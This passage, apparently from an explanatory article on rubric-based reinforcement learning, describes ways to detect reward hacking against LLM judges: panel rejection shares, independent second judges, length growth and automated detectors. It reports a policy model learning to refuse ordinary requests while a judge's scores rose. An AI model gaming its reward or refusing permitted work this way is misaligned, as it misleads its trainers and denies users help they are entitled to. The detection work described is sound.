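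For rubrics, a more sensitive measure covers only the criteria that the judge has newly credited since the last checkpoint. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* computes the share of these, weighted by importance, that all three panel members reject. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. The measure requires three calls to frontier models for every criterion and prompt at each checkpoint, so the paper uses a fixed sample of 300 prompts per subject.

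If there are no gold labels, a second judge can score a sample of responses without contributing to the reward. This judge should come from a different model family and use a different prompt. If its scores will also serve as the final test, they should not be used to choose which checkpoint to keep. A growing gap between the two judges' scores is a warning sign of exploitation, but a small gap is weaker evidence of safety because the same exploit may raise both scores. In the reasoning-judge experiment, gpt-oss-120b's ratings rose while the Llama policy was learning to refuse ordinary requests.

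Reading a sample of responses exposed that strategy, which had not shown up in any score. Response length is another signal that takes little effort to check. In Plesner and colleagues' legal and financial runs, average length grew from about 2,000 tokens to nearly the 5,000-token limit, which cut off between 35 and 96 per cent of responses by the end. A change in length doesn't prove hacking, since longer answers may be better, but it is a reason to inspect the responses.

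Part of this inspection could be automated. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides an automated detector that examines the policy's training responses, and a testbed that plants known biases in a judge. Gupta and Joshi also describe an experiment in which an auditing agent, blind to the judge, flagged all six hacked runs. A detector's false-alarm rate matters as much as its detection rate, because a trainer who stops at every warning could lose real improvements.
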